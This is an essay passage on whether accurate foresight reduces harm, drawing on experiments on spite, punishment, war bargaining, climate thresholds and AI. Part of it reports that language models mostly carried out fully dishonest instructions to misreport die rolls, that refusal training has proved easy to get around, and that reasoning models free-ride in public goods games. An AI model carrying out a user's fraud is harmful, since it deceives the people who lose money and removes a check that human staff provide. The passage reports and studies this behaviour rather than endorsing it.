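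*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports an experiment without unfair gifts. Forty students at Tilburg University, in anonymous pairs, earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings. Doing so neither cost nor earned them anything, so placing even a slightly negative weight on the partner's earnings was a sufficient reason to do it. When victims could see what their partners had done, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. When earnings were also subject to random losses, so that victims usually couldn't tell who was responsible, students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions. Students who had earned little destroyed no more than the others, which makes envy an unlikely explanation.

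The students knew equally well in both versions what they were doing to their partners, but the partners could find out more in the open version. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the low rate in that version to fear of retaliation, since the pairs stayed together for several rounds. The partners' ability to find out who had harmed them therefore deterred harm.

Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, though. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, had people play only once and charged them for destroying money. People still destroyed money more often when it might have disappeared anyway. Perhaps people find it easier to be nasty when they can tell themselves they may have made no difference.

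### Fear or spite?

In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroy money in about 30% of cases when they have the chance. But much of this may be self-defence. In many of the games both players can attack, and a player who expects to lose money may attack first or want to retaliate.

*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments that separate fear from spite. In one by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to respond. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a simpler game run by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players attacked when both could, but only 4% did when the other player was defenceless. Most of those who had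 attacked switched to a shield when the experimenters offered one.

The weak claim fits the case of someone who attacks a harmless partner out of fear, because that person has made a mistake that a trustworthy forecast of the partner's behaviour would correct.

In other experiments, fear can't explain all of the destruction. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of people destroyed money when they were in no danger, and Chowdhury and colleagues found 11%. In Abbink and Herrmann's game, when random losses could hide who was responsible, 25.8% of participants destroyed money, and 56.3% of those expected their partners to do the same. The rest, who had no such fear, make up roughly 11% of all participants. So perhaps one person in ten will hurt a stranger for no material reason when the stakes are small and the cost is low. Some of them may only have been bored, since Jeon and Mago report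 that people destroyed less when they had something else to do.

Information can also create a motive. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, more than 400 Americans could reduce another person's income at no cost to themselves. When they learned the other person's politics, both Democrats and Republicans became more destructive. They used a true belief about the victim to decide whom to hurt. In the choice rule, the new fact lowered *w* instead of correcting *p* or *h*.

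Circumstances seem to matter too. When Prediger and colleagues ran a version of the game with livestock herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed money, compared with 23.3% of those from better areas. If scarcity explains the difference, better grazing might reduce spite more than any amount of information about the effects of spite.

### Punishing people who help

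The victims in the games so far had done nothing in particular, but some people also harm those who have just helped them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In groups of four, each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver, so it cost the giver 0.6 tokens and gave the other three a total of 1.2. Each student earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if no one contributed.

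The students then saw what the others had given and could punish them. Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Punishing people who give too little can make sense, because they may give more next time. But some students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. This was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens students punished generous members about as harshly as stingy ones.

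Across the 16 cities, average contributions were lower where students punished generous members more, with a correlation of −0.90. Average contributions in Boston were 9.3 tokens in games without punishment and 18 in games with it. In Athens they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Spending a token to take three from someone who has just helped you requires a weight below −1/3 on their payoff, unless you expect to benefit later.

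Revenge is one explanation. The students never learned who had punished them, but a stingy student could guess that it was one of the generous members. Overall, students punished generous members more after being punished themselves, though the pattern was clear in only about half the cities. A punisher may also resent a generous person for making others look bad, or want to end up with more than them. A few may have hoped to make someone who was already giving give even more.

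More information wouldn't necessarily help. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis ran a version of the experiment in 2008 in which people learned who had punished them and could strike back. Many did, and people became less willing to punish those who gave too little. Knowing who had punished them would have protected some innocent people from revenge, but it also let people retaliate against the actual punisher.

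Herrmann and colleagues found less punishment of generous members in countries where the rule of law is stronger and where people disapprove more of tax evasion and fare dodging. They had one group of students per city, so they can't show that better courts or stronger norms cause the difference. But the students in every city had the same facts about the game, so differences in knowledge of the payoffs can't explain the variation between cities.

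### Harm as a means, a pleasure or a duty

Robbers usually want money, and frightening the shopkeeper is a means of getting it. For the factory owner, harm is a by-product of making money. Either would be just as happy to get the money harmlessly. Better foresight could make such people less harmful by showing them a legal way to earn as much, or by correctly warning them that they will be caught. It could also help them profit from harmful acts, as it helped the burglar.

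A few people enjoy the harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which 71 people chose between unpleasant tasks, including cleaning toilets and grinding up live bugs in a machine. The participants didn't know that a barrier kept the bugs safe. Just over a quarter chose to kill the bugs, and those who scored highest on a measure of sadism were the most likely to do so. Sadists who chose to kill bugs also reported more pleasure than sadists who chose another task.

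Because killing bugs may seem a poor guide to cruelty towards people, Erin Buckels, who led the research, and her colleagues ran a second experiment, in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Only the sadists were willing to do a boring task to earn the chance. For these people, accurately foreseeing the victim's pain is part of the attraction. Pearce would say that they don't really grasp the pain, but a forecast won't make them feel it.

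In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence belongs to neither group, because people who hurt or kill usually feel that they ought to. A father beats his son because he believes a good father must enforce obedience, and a clan kills a member of another clan to avenge one of its own. In their view, such violence creates, protects or repairs relationships that the attackers consider right.

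Fiske and Rai collect examples from many cultures and periods, which makes it hard to deny that moral motives for violence are common. The claim that most violence has such motives is more doubtful. People who have hurt someone have an obvious reason to say that the victim deserved it, and the envelope-stuffing experiment suggests that people can sincerely adopt a moral view that suits them. The claim also depends on how broadly one defines a moral motive. If a gang member's wish to keep his standing counts as one, a large share of violence will qualify.

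Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), found that people were more willing to harm someone for personal gain if they saw the victim as less than human. It made no such difference when they thought the victim deserved the harm. A plausible reason is that someone who wants to punish wants the victim to feel pain and understand why, which requires a full human mind. So a more vivid sense of victims' minds may restrain people who harm for gain but not those who harm to punish.

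An avenger may be after the wrong man, or expect the killing to end a feud that it will prolong. Correcting these beliefs would prevent some deaths. But if he is right about all the facts and still thinks the killing is his duty, his mistake is a moral one, and no forecast will correct it.

### What Exxon predicted

Laboratory games involve individuals and small sums. The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) is a well-documented case of an organisation that had good forecasts of a large harm. Its scientists began studying carbon dioxide in the 1970s, and in 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed top managers on the greenhouse effect.

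Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, collected the projections that Exxon's scientists produced or reported in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003, and compared each projected rate of warming with the observed rate. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with observations. The average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade, much the same as in projections by academic and government scientists.

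They also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no change. The company's projections averaged about 72%. Its scientists had correctly rejected the idea that an ice age was coming, and correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

In public, the company stressed doubt. Lee Raymond, its chief executive, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. Two years later he dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

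Meanwhile, parts of the company used the science, which forecast harm to other people, to estimate the company's own costs. According to a 2015 investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, researchers at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, studied how warming would affect drilling in the Arctic. Their leading ice expert told engineers in the early 1990s that warming could lower the cost of exploration.

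ExxonMobil denies that it knew about climate change and hid it, and says that critics have misrepresented its research. In its favour, its scientists published much of their work in journals, where anyone could read it. Executives also don't always believe what their company's scientists know. Raymond may have sincerely distrusted the models, perhaps because he had strong reasons to want them to be wrong. If so, the company is closer to the people who don't press the button than to the mostly selfish factory owner.

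It is also hard to say how much harm Exxon's public statements did, because that depends on what governments would have done if the company had told the public what its scientists expected. Oil also brings large benefits, and other companies would have sold much of it if Exxon hadn't. But the case is strong evidence that accurate foresight is not enough to make an organisation act on it. As forecasts improved, an oil company had more to gain from other people doubting them. In the terms of the choice rule, Exxon had a good estimate of *p* and encouraged voters to hold a lower one.

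### Would cleverer people do less harm?

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about human minds. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider what would happen if drugs, genetic changes or other methods made people much more intelligent. They expect large benefits but think the dangers would be greater unless people's motives also improved.

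Their main premise is that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Almost anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians today, but few of us will ever have the chance to save that many people at once. As scientific knowledge spreads, more people become able to cause a catastrophe, which could happen if just one of them wanted it to.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. If 1,000 people are able to, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 1% per decade. With 100,000 such people, the risk rises to about 63%, even though each person's chance is the same. Halving that chance would reduce the risk only to 39%. Returning the risk to 1% would require cutting each person's chance by a factor of 100.

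Persson and Savulescu conclude that it is urgent to find ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including biological ones if they prove safe. The calculation supports their view that ability without better motives is dangerous. But it also suggests that moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone, and the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably the least likely to volunteer.

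John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), replies that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs. Racists, for example, typically believe false things about the people they despise. Reason and education can correct such beliefs, and cognitive enhancement might help. Harris also fears that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom, and with it the virtue of choosing well. He objects to holding back knowledge until people are morally better, because delay also harms people. If a new vaccine would save 100,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would lead to half a million deaths that the vaccine could have prevented.

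Evidence about schooling partly supports Harris. The economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti found in 2004 that American laws keeping teenagers in school longer led to fewer arrests and less imprisonment. But this may be because people with more schooling earn more, and so have more to lose by going to prison, rather than because they have better beliefs. In that case, education made crime less profitable for them without changing how much they cared about its victims.

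Harris's argument is also mainly about typical people, whereas Persson and Savulescu worry about the worst few. Both could be right, since education might halve ordinary crime and still leave some educated people who want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates, and in 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. They chose the gas because they knew it was deadly. They killed far fewer people than they might have because they lacked technical knowledge.

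Harris's point about delay still matters, because most knowledge that could help a murderer helps many more people who aren't murderers. Defenders can use it too, for instance to develop treatments for a poison. Whether more knowledge is dangerous on balance depends on the field and on whether attacking is easier than defending. Persson and Savulescu's premise that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them is plausible in general, but it may not hold in every field.

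Adam Carter and Emma Gordon question whether one can separate cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2015), they argue that thinking well involves some moral goods. Being good also requires cognitive abilities, because a kind person who can't foresee the effects of an action will often do harm.

They seem right that moral improvement needs some cognitive improvement. The reverse claim, that cognitive improvement needs moral improvement, is less convincing if the danger comes from a narrow skill. Excellent thinking may include treating opposing views fairly, but a person can get better at chemistry without becoming more fair-minded. Persson and Savulescu's argument needs only this narrow kind of improvement. A computer program that makes predictions for its user separates cognitive from moral improvement even more completely, because it adds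 to what the user can do without otherwise changing the user's mind.

### When an AI follows its user

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence. They call a system aligned if its goals match those of some person or group. If that group is the system's users or designers, anyone in the group can use the system against outsiders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment can make misuse easier, because an AI with its own aims may be dangerous, but its user can't rely on it to carry out a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the AI has an 80% chance of doing what the user intends at each one. If every step has to go right, the plan succeeds about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. The improvement is the same for harmful plans as for beneficial ones.

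Not every kind of alignment helps criminals. A company can train a system to refuse harmful requests, which aligns it less closely with the user making them and more closely with everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that if a system took into account the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have nobody outside that group to harm on a user's behalf. So the trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse isn't logically necessary.

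They think it exists in practice for two reasons. First, training that makes a system helpful and accurate is useful for almost any purpose, but training that makes it refuse harmful requests has so far been easy to get around or undo. Second, the methods developers use to give a system good goals would also let them, or a government that controlled them, give it bad ones. They admit that much of this is speculative, because nobody knows how developers will train such systems.

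The problem also affects a feature that many safety researchers want, which is the ability of operators to correct an AI's goals. This ability lets them fix a mistake in the AI's training, but it gives a malicious operator the same power. An AI with permanently fixed goals would be harder to redirect, but nobody could repair it if its developers had chosen the goals badly.

A system that only partly matches its user's wishes might avoid both dangers if it were reliable enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a complicated crime. This seems unsafe to rely on, because some harmful plans have only one or two steps, and a moderately reliable system could carry those out. In the example above, a two-step plan would succeed 64% of the time at 80% reliability per step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that partial alignment could in the worst case leave people with both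 dangers.

They have more confidence in measures outside the AI, such as independent risk assessments, legal liability for harm and less frantic competition between developers. These could reduce the danger from misaligned systems without making misuse easier. Publishing powerful models for anyone to run is a harder case, because it gives more people a chance to misuse them, but keeping them in a few hands gives those few an enormous advantage over everyone else. Persson and Savulescu's argument about numbers supports keeping them in few hands, as long as those few can be trusted.

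### Asking a machine to cheat

Most misuse will be less dramatic than terrorism. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and knew that a higher reported number would earn them more money, so no one who cheated was mistaken about anything relevant.

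When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine make the reports and told it what to do in one of three ways:

| How people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a general goal, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Writing "if the die shows one, report six" is plainly asking for a lie, whereas moving a dial towards profit feels more like stating a preference. Some participants who used the dial may not have thought they were cheating. If so, the dial's effect on deliberate dishonesty would be smaller than it appears in the table, but anyone who lost money to the machine would have lost just as much.

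The experiments suggest that how much people care about honesty can change, and the hidden-payoff games suggest the same about how much they care about others. A more capable tool can therefore do harm both by carrying out dishonest plans people already had and by tempting people who would never have told the lie themselves.

In further experiments, participants gave written instructions either to a language model or to another person. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from people, but the models mostly followed fully dishonest instructions, which the human assistants mostly refused. A dishonest manager needs accountants and clerks to go along with a fraud, and some of them refuse or report it. Replacing them with software that follows dishonest instructions removes that protection, even if the manager is no more dishonest than before.

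The researchers also added warnings against cheating to the models' instructions. General appeals to ethics had little effect. The most effective warning named the task, prohibited misreporting, and appeared alongside the user's request. Some models cheated even with that warning. Newer models may refuse more often, but someone can write a warning this specific only if they think of the fraud before the user does.

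## Groups in which everyone knows the outcome

Every member of a group may foresee a bad result, want to avoid it, and still help bring it about. Google DeepMind's researchers would classify this as a structural risk, because no single member could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

### A game without mistakes

Economists study the problem with the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities, called the public goods game. The experimenter multiplies what the four players give by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four. If each player gives either all 20 of their tokens or nothing, they earn:

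| Players who give | Each giver earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player 12 more than giving them, whatever the others do. Four players who care only about their own earnings will therefore all keep them and finish with 20 each, though each would have had 32 if all had given. Nobody has made a mistake. Each player correctly expects the others to give nothing, so an AI that announced the result beforehand would tell them nothing new.

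A higher weight on others would change the result. A player who keeps the tokens gains 12, while the other three lose 8 each, or 24 in total, so under the choice rule a player gives if *w* is above one half. With 100 players and the same multiplier, the threshold rises only to about 0.62. But in Levine's estimates, the most generous players gave a stranger a weight of only 0.29.

### Repetition and punishment

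In experiments, people give more than this predicts, at least at first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual pattern, in which contributions start fairly high and fall as people play more rounds. Players may learn that they earn more by keeping their money, or the generous ones may lose patience with the rest, but in either case more experience of the consequences doesn't raise contributions.

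In theory, repetition can make giving worthwhile even for selfish players. Suppose all four give everything until someone keeps their tokens, and nobody gives anything after that. A player who free-rides gains 12 tokens in the round when they first do it, then loses 12 in every later round by getting 20 instead of 32. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, nobody gains on average by free-riding.

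This works only if the players don't know when the game will end. If everyone knows that round ten is the last, selfish players have no reason to give anything in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they have no reason to give anything in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so knowing exactly when the game ends removes their reason to cooperate. Even when nobody knows the end, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because a group in which nobody ever gives is also stable.

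Punishment changes the payoffs directly. If each token spent on punishment takes three from the free-rider, spending four cancels the gain of 12. The other three players could share that cost and still be better off if the punishment made the free-rider give next time. But each would prefer the others to pay, which is a second free-rider problem.

People often overcome this problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that didn't. By the end, about 93% had chosen the group that allowed them, and contributions averaged 18.3 tokens out of 20. But punishment didn't help in Athens, where students also used it against generous members.

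### Two ways to reach a war nobody needed

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both sides suffer losses from war. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A has a 0.7 probability of winning it in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. A expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.2, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

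Some leaders are irrational, and some enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms. Leaders of the second kind have a low *w*, like the mostly selfish factory owner. Fearon thinks they are very important in practice, but he sets both kinds aside to ask why a state that acts rationally in its own interest would ever miss the better deal. He finds two convincing reasons.

One is private information. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40% chance. A strong A will accept no less than 0.6 of the territory, and a weak A no less than 0.3. If B offers 0.6, there is no war and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A fights and B gets 0.2 on average. The low offer therefore gives B an average of 0.45, which is more than 0.4, so B makes it despite the 50% chance of war.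 If B knew how strong A was, it would offer just enough for A to accept, and there would be no war.

A strong A can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get the better offer. Proving its strength might also mean showing B the plans that make A strong. So this kind of war requires both ignorance and a reason to lie. A source that both sides trusted could prevent such a war, so this is a good case for the weak claim.

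The other reason is a *commitment problem*, where a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it until the end. As before, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win 70% of the time if it fought now, but only 30% of the time in the second period, because B is growing stronger. Both sides know all of this.

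- If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 in each period, minus the cost of 0.1, which comes to 1.3. B expects 0.5.
- If A keeps the peace, B can give it the whole territory in the first period, worth 1. In the second period A could get only 0.2 by fighting, so B offers 0.2. A's total is 1.2.

A therefore attacks. Yet both would be better off without a war if A received 0.7 of the territory in each period, for totals of 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. B would sign that agreement in the first period, but in the second B would gain 0.5 by breaking it and offering A only 0.2, and A knows this. A more accurate forecast would only make A more certain that B would break its promise.

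The example assumes that B has all the bargaining power in the second period. B could get 0.6 by fighting then, so a very skilful A might hold out for 0.4, which would make peace worth 1.4 to A. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for war that doesn't depend on bargaining skill. Nobody can credibly promise to accept less than they could get by fighting. If A's chance of winning fell to 10%, B could get 0.8 by fighting in the second period. A could then count on at most 0.2, however well it bargained, and would attack. In Powell's general result, war follows when a rapid shift in power is bigger than what the two sides would save by staying at peace.

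A may not expect B ever to invade. Fearon points out that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is about motives, though. The leaders may have misjudged how power was shifting, so some of those wars may have been mistakes.

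Repetition can't solve every commitment problem, because the victim of a betrayal can't always retaliate. A cheated player in the public goods game can stop giving. But Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. If one shoots the other dead, the victim can't retaliate.

States would face the same problem if attacking first brought a large enough advantage. Suppose whichever side strikes first wins 65% of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. Each would then need at least 55% of the territory to make attacking unattractive, and they can't both have that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but until then they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks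 a first-strike advantage mainly leaves fewer deals that would hold, which makes other disputes more dangerous.

### When learning more brings war closer

Powell thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. In the usual models, states that knew everything about each other would always find a deal, so learning should make war less likely. He argues that the 1930s don't fit. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As the British learned more, they became confident that he wanted more than they would give, and war came closer. Learning this in 1939 didn't help them find a deal, though if they had known it years earlier they might have deterred him or fought a smaller war.

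Mistakes about the other side's strength and determination don't explain long civil wars well either. According to figures Powell takes from Fearon's later work, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon observes that after a few years each side typically has a good idea of the other's strength and determination, yet they keep fighting.

Powell also examines disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Fearon had treated these as a possible third cause of war. Powell replies that if one side would win the site by fighting with a probability of 0.7, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result. He compares this to two companies in a contract dispute, which can save money by going to arbitration instead of court, but only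 if the arbitrator's decision binds them.

Information can sometimes prevent a commitment problem from arising. A country's power may jump because it decides to arm, for example by building a nuclear weapon. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a country has good reason not to start such a programme if a rival would see it in time and attack. Preventive war then becomes likely mainly when the rival can't tell whether the country is arming. Better monitoring would help in those cases, but it wouldn't stop a country from becoming more powerful through ordinary economic growth.

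### Knowing where disaster begins

Knowledge can lead some groups to cooperate instead of free-riding. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every member of a group received €0.05 for each chip anyone in the group bought. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member an average of €15.

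Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. For others, a computerised wheel set the number afterwards, between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the exact size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| What the students didn't know | Average target proposed | Average pledge per student | Average bought by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
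|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine members buy 15 each. The tenth member can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid a loss of €15, so even a completely selfish student should do it. The students still have to believe that the others will buy their share, but the announcements help, because nobody gains by breaking a promise to buy 15 chips.

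When the number could be anything from 100 to 200, no single chip is decisive, and each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 from the chip itself. So, as in the public goods game, a student who buys a chip loses money, spending €1 to get €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

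Students pledged more chips but bought fewer when they didn't know the threshold. About four fifths of them bought fewer than they had pledged. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

Telling the students exactly how bad the catastrophe would be made no clear difference, but telling them the threshold at which it would begin made a very large difference. A climate model that gave better estimates of the damage but still couldn't locate the threshold might therefore do little to increase cooperation.

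Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, similarly found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and that uncertainty generally made things worse. Groups don't need to know the threshold exactly, though. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, a selfish student still gains by buying the last expensive chip if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, say from 143 to 157. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line.

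So a small improvement in a forecast could have a large effect if it crosses that line, while a large one that doesn't cross it might have almost none. Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face one than when they face only gradual damage.

These were single games among similar students with small sums at stake, and countries differ much more in what they can afford and what they could lose. Knowing the threshold also makes a group vulnerable to any one member. In both groups that failed despite knowing it, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. If the group had needed 250 chips, more than it could buy, a selfish student who knew this would have bought none.

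Barrett and Dannenberg don't expect science to remove most of the uncertainty about climate thresholds, so they recommend changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so a country benefits from joining once enough others have joined. That gives countries the same kind of reason to cooperate as a known threshold gave the students.

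### When a forecast destroys insurance

I. J. Good's theorem about free information covers only people who decide alone. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that everyone in a group can expect to lose if they all learn the truth too early.

Suppose a farmer on a hill harvests 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, while a farmer in the valley harvests 80 in a wet year and 200 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree before the season to share their corn equally, each is certain to get 140 sacks. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, whoever is going to have 200 sacks will refuse to share. Each farmer still gets 140 sacks on average, but has to get by on 80 in bad years.

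Hirshleifer's numerical example assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the harvest, so each extra sack matters less than the one before. An even chance of 200 or 80 sacks is then worth the same as a certain 126 or so. Each farmer would therefore give up as many as 13 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed.

The forecast does harm only if it comes before the farmers have made a binding agreement. The result also assumes that they can't use the forecast to grow more. If they could plant a different crop in a dry year, the larger harvest might make up for the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model and finds conditions under which accurate public information leaves people worse off even when it is free.

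Medical prediction could have the same effect. Suppose an AI could tell at birth who would need expensive treatment at 50. Insurers would charge those people nearly the full cost, and everyone else would have little reason to share it. Some people would benefit from earlier treatment, but if a disease can't be prevented, the main effect would be to make the people who get it pay alone. A government could avoid this by requiring everyone to join the same scheme, or by forbidding insurers to use the predictions. Either rule works by constraining people who would want to leave the shared insurance once they knew they were healthy.

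A forecast that only one person has causes a different problem. Hirshleifer shows that a trader who secretly knows next year's weather can make a large profit from people who don't, even if the knowledge adds nothing to the harvest. Traders may therefore spend more to get forecasts first than the forecasts are worth to everyone combined.

### Language models in the same games

AI systems that act for people may soon face these problems with one another. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, should be better at foreseeing the results of each choice. In two studies from 2025, most reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary language models did.

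Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a single round of a public goods game with four players, in which contributions doubled and each player gave everything or nothing. They ran each model 100 times:

| Company | Model without explicit reasoning | Times it gave | Reasoning version | Times it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
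| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | the same, with extended thinking | 93 |

The Claude result shows that reasoning doesn't have to destroy cooperation, and the DeepSeek result shows that a model can free-ride without reasoning. OpenAI's and Google's pairs may also differ in more than reasoning, since each company trains its two models separately.

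To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself reason in steps. It gave 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% when it worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and one of its lists ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, so some of the drop may come from the content of the steps rather than the extra reasoning.

They also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 averaged 740. When two copies of each played together, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o then gave less as the rounds went on, and cooperation in these groups fell below 50%. A company that compared the two models inside a mixed group would conclude that o1 was the better agent, even though replacing every GPT-4o with o1 would lower the earnings of every agent in the group.

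Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a longer game with punishments and rewards. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined a group with sanctions or a group without them, then gave up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on punishments and rewards. With all seven copies in that group and nobody using sanctions, each would earn 52 tokens a round if all gave everything and 40 if all gave nothing.

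| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Each of the five reasoning models or settings gave less than each of the four ordinary models. Across the three o3-mini settings, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. Giving more didn't guarantee a better result. At high effort, o3-mini gave the most of the three and earned the least, less than the 40 tokens it could have had by doing nothing. This is probably because it used punishment more, relative to rewards, than the other models did, and each punishment destroys four tokens in all.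 There was only one run at that setting, so the pattern may be chance.

The two studies' results also differ for DeepSeek-V3, which rarely gave in the single round but gave most of its tokens in the longer game. A game's rules may affect giving as much as the choice of model does.

These results don't measure how much each model cares about others, since a language model has no use for the tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models what to aim for, so each had to guess, and a reasoning model trained on mathematics problems may assume that it should maximise its own score. o1-mini's explanations fit this interpretation. It noted that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, and concluded that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. It was right about the consequences, at least within the round.

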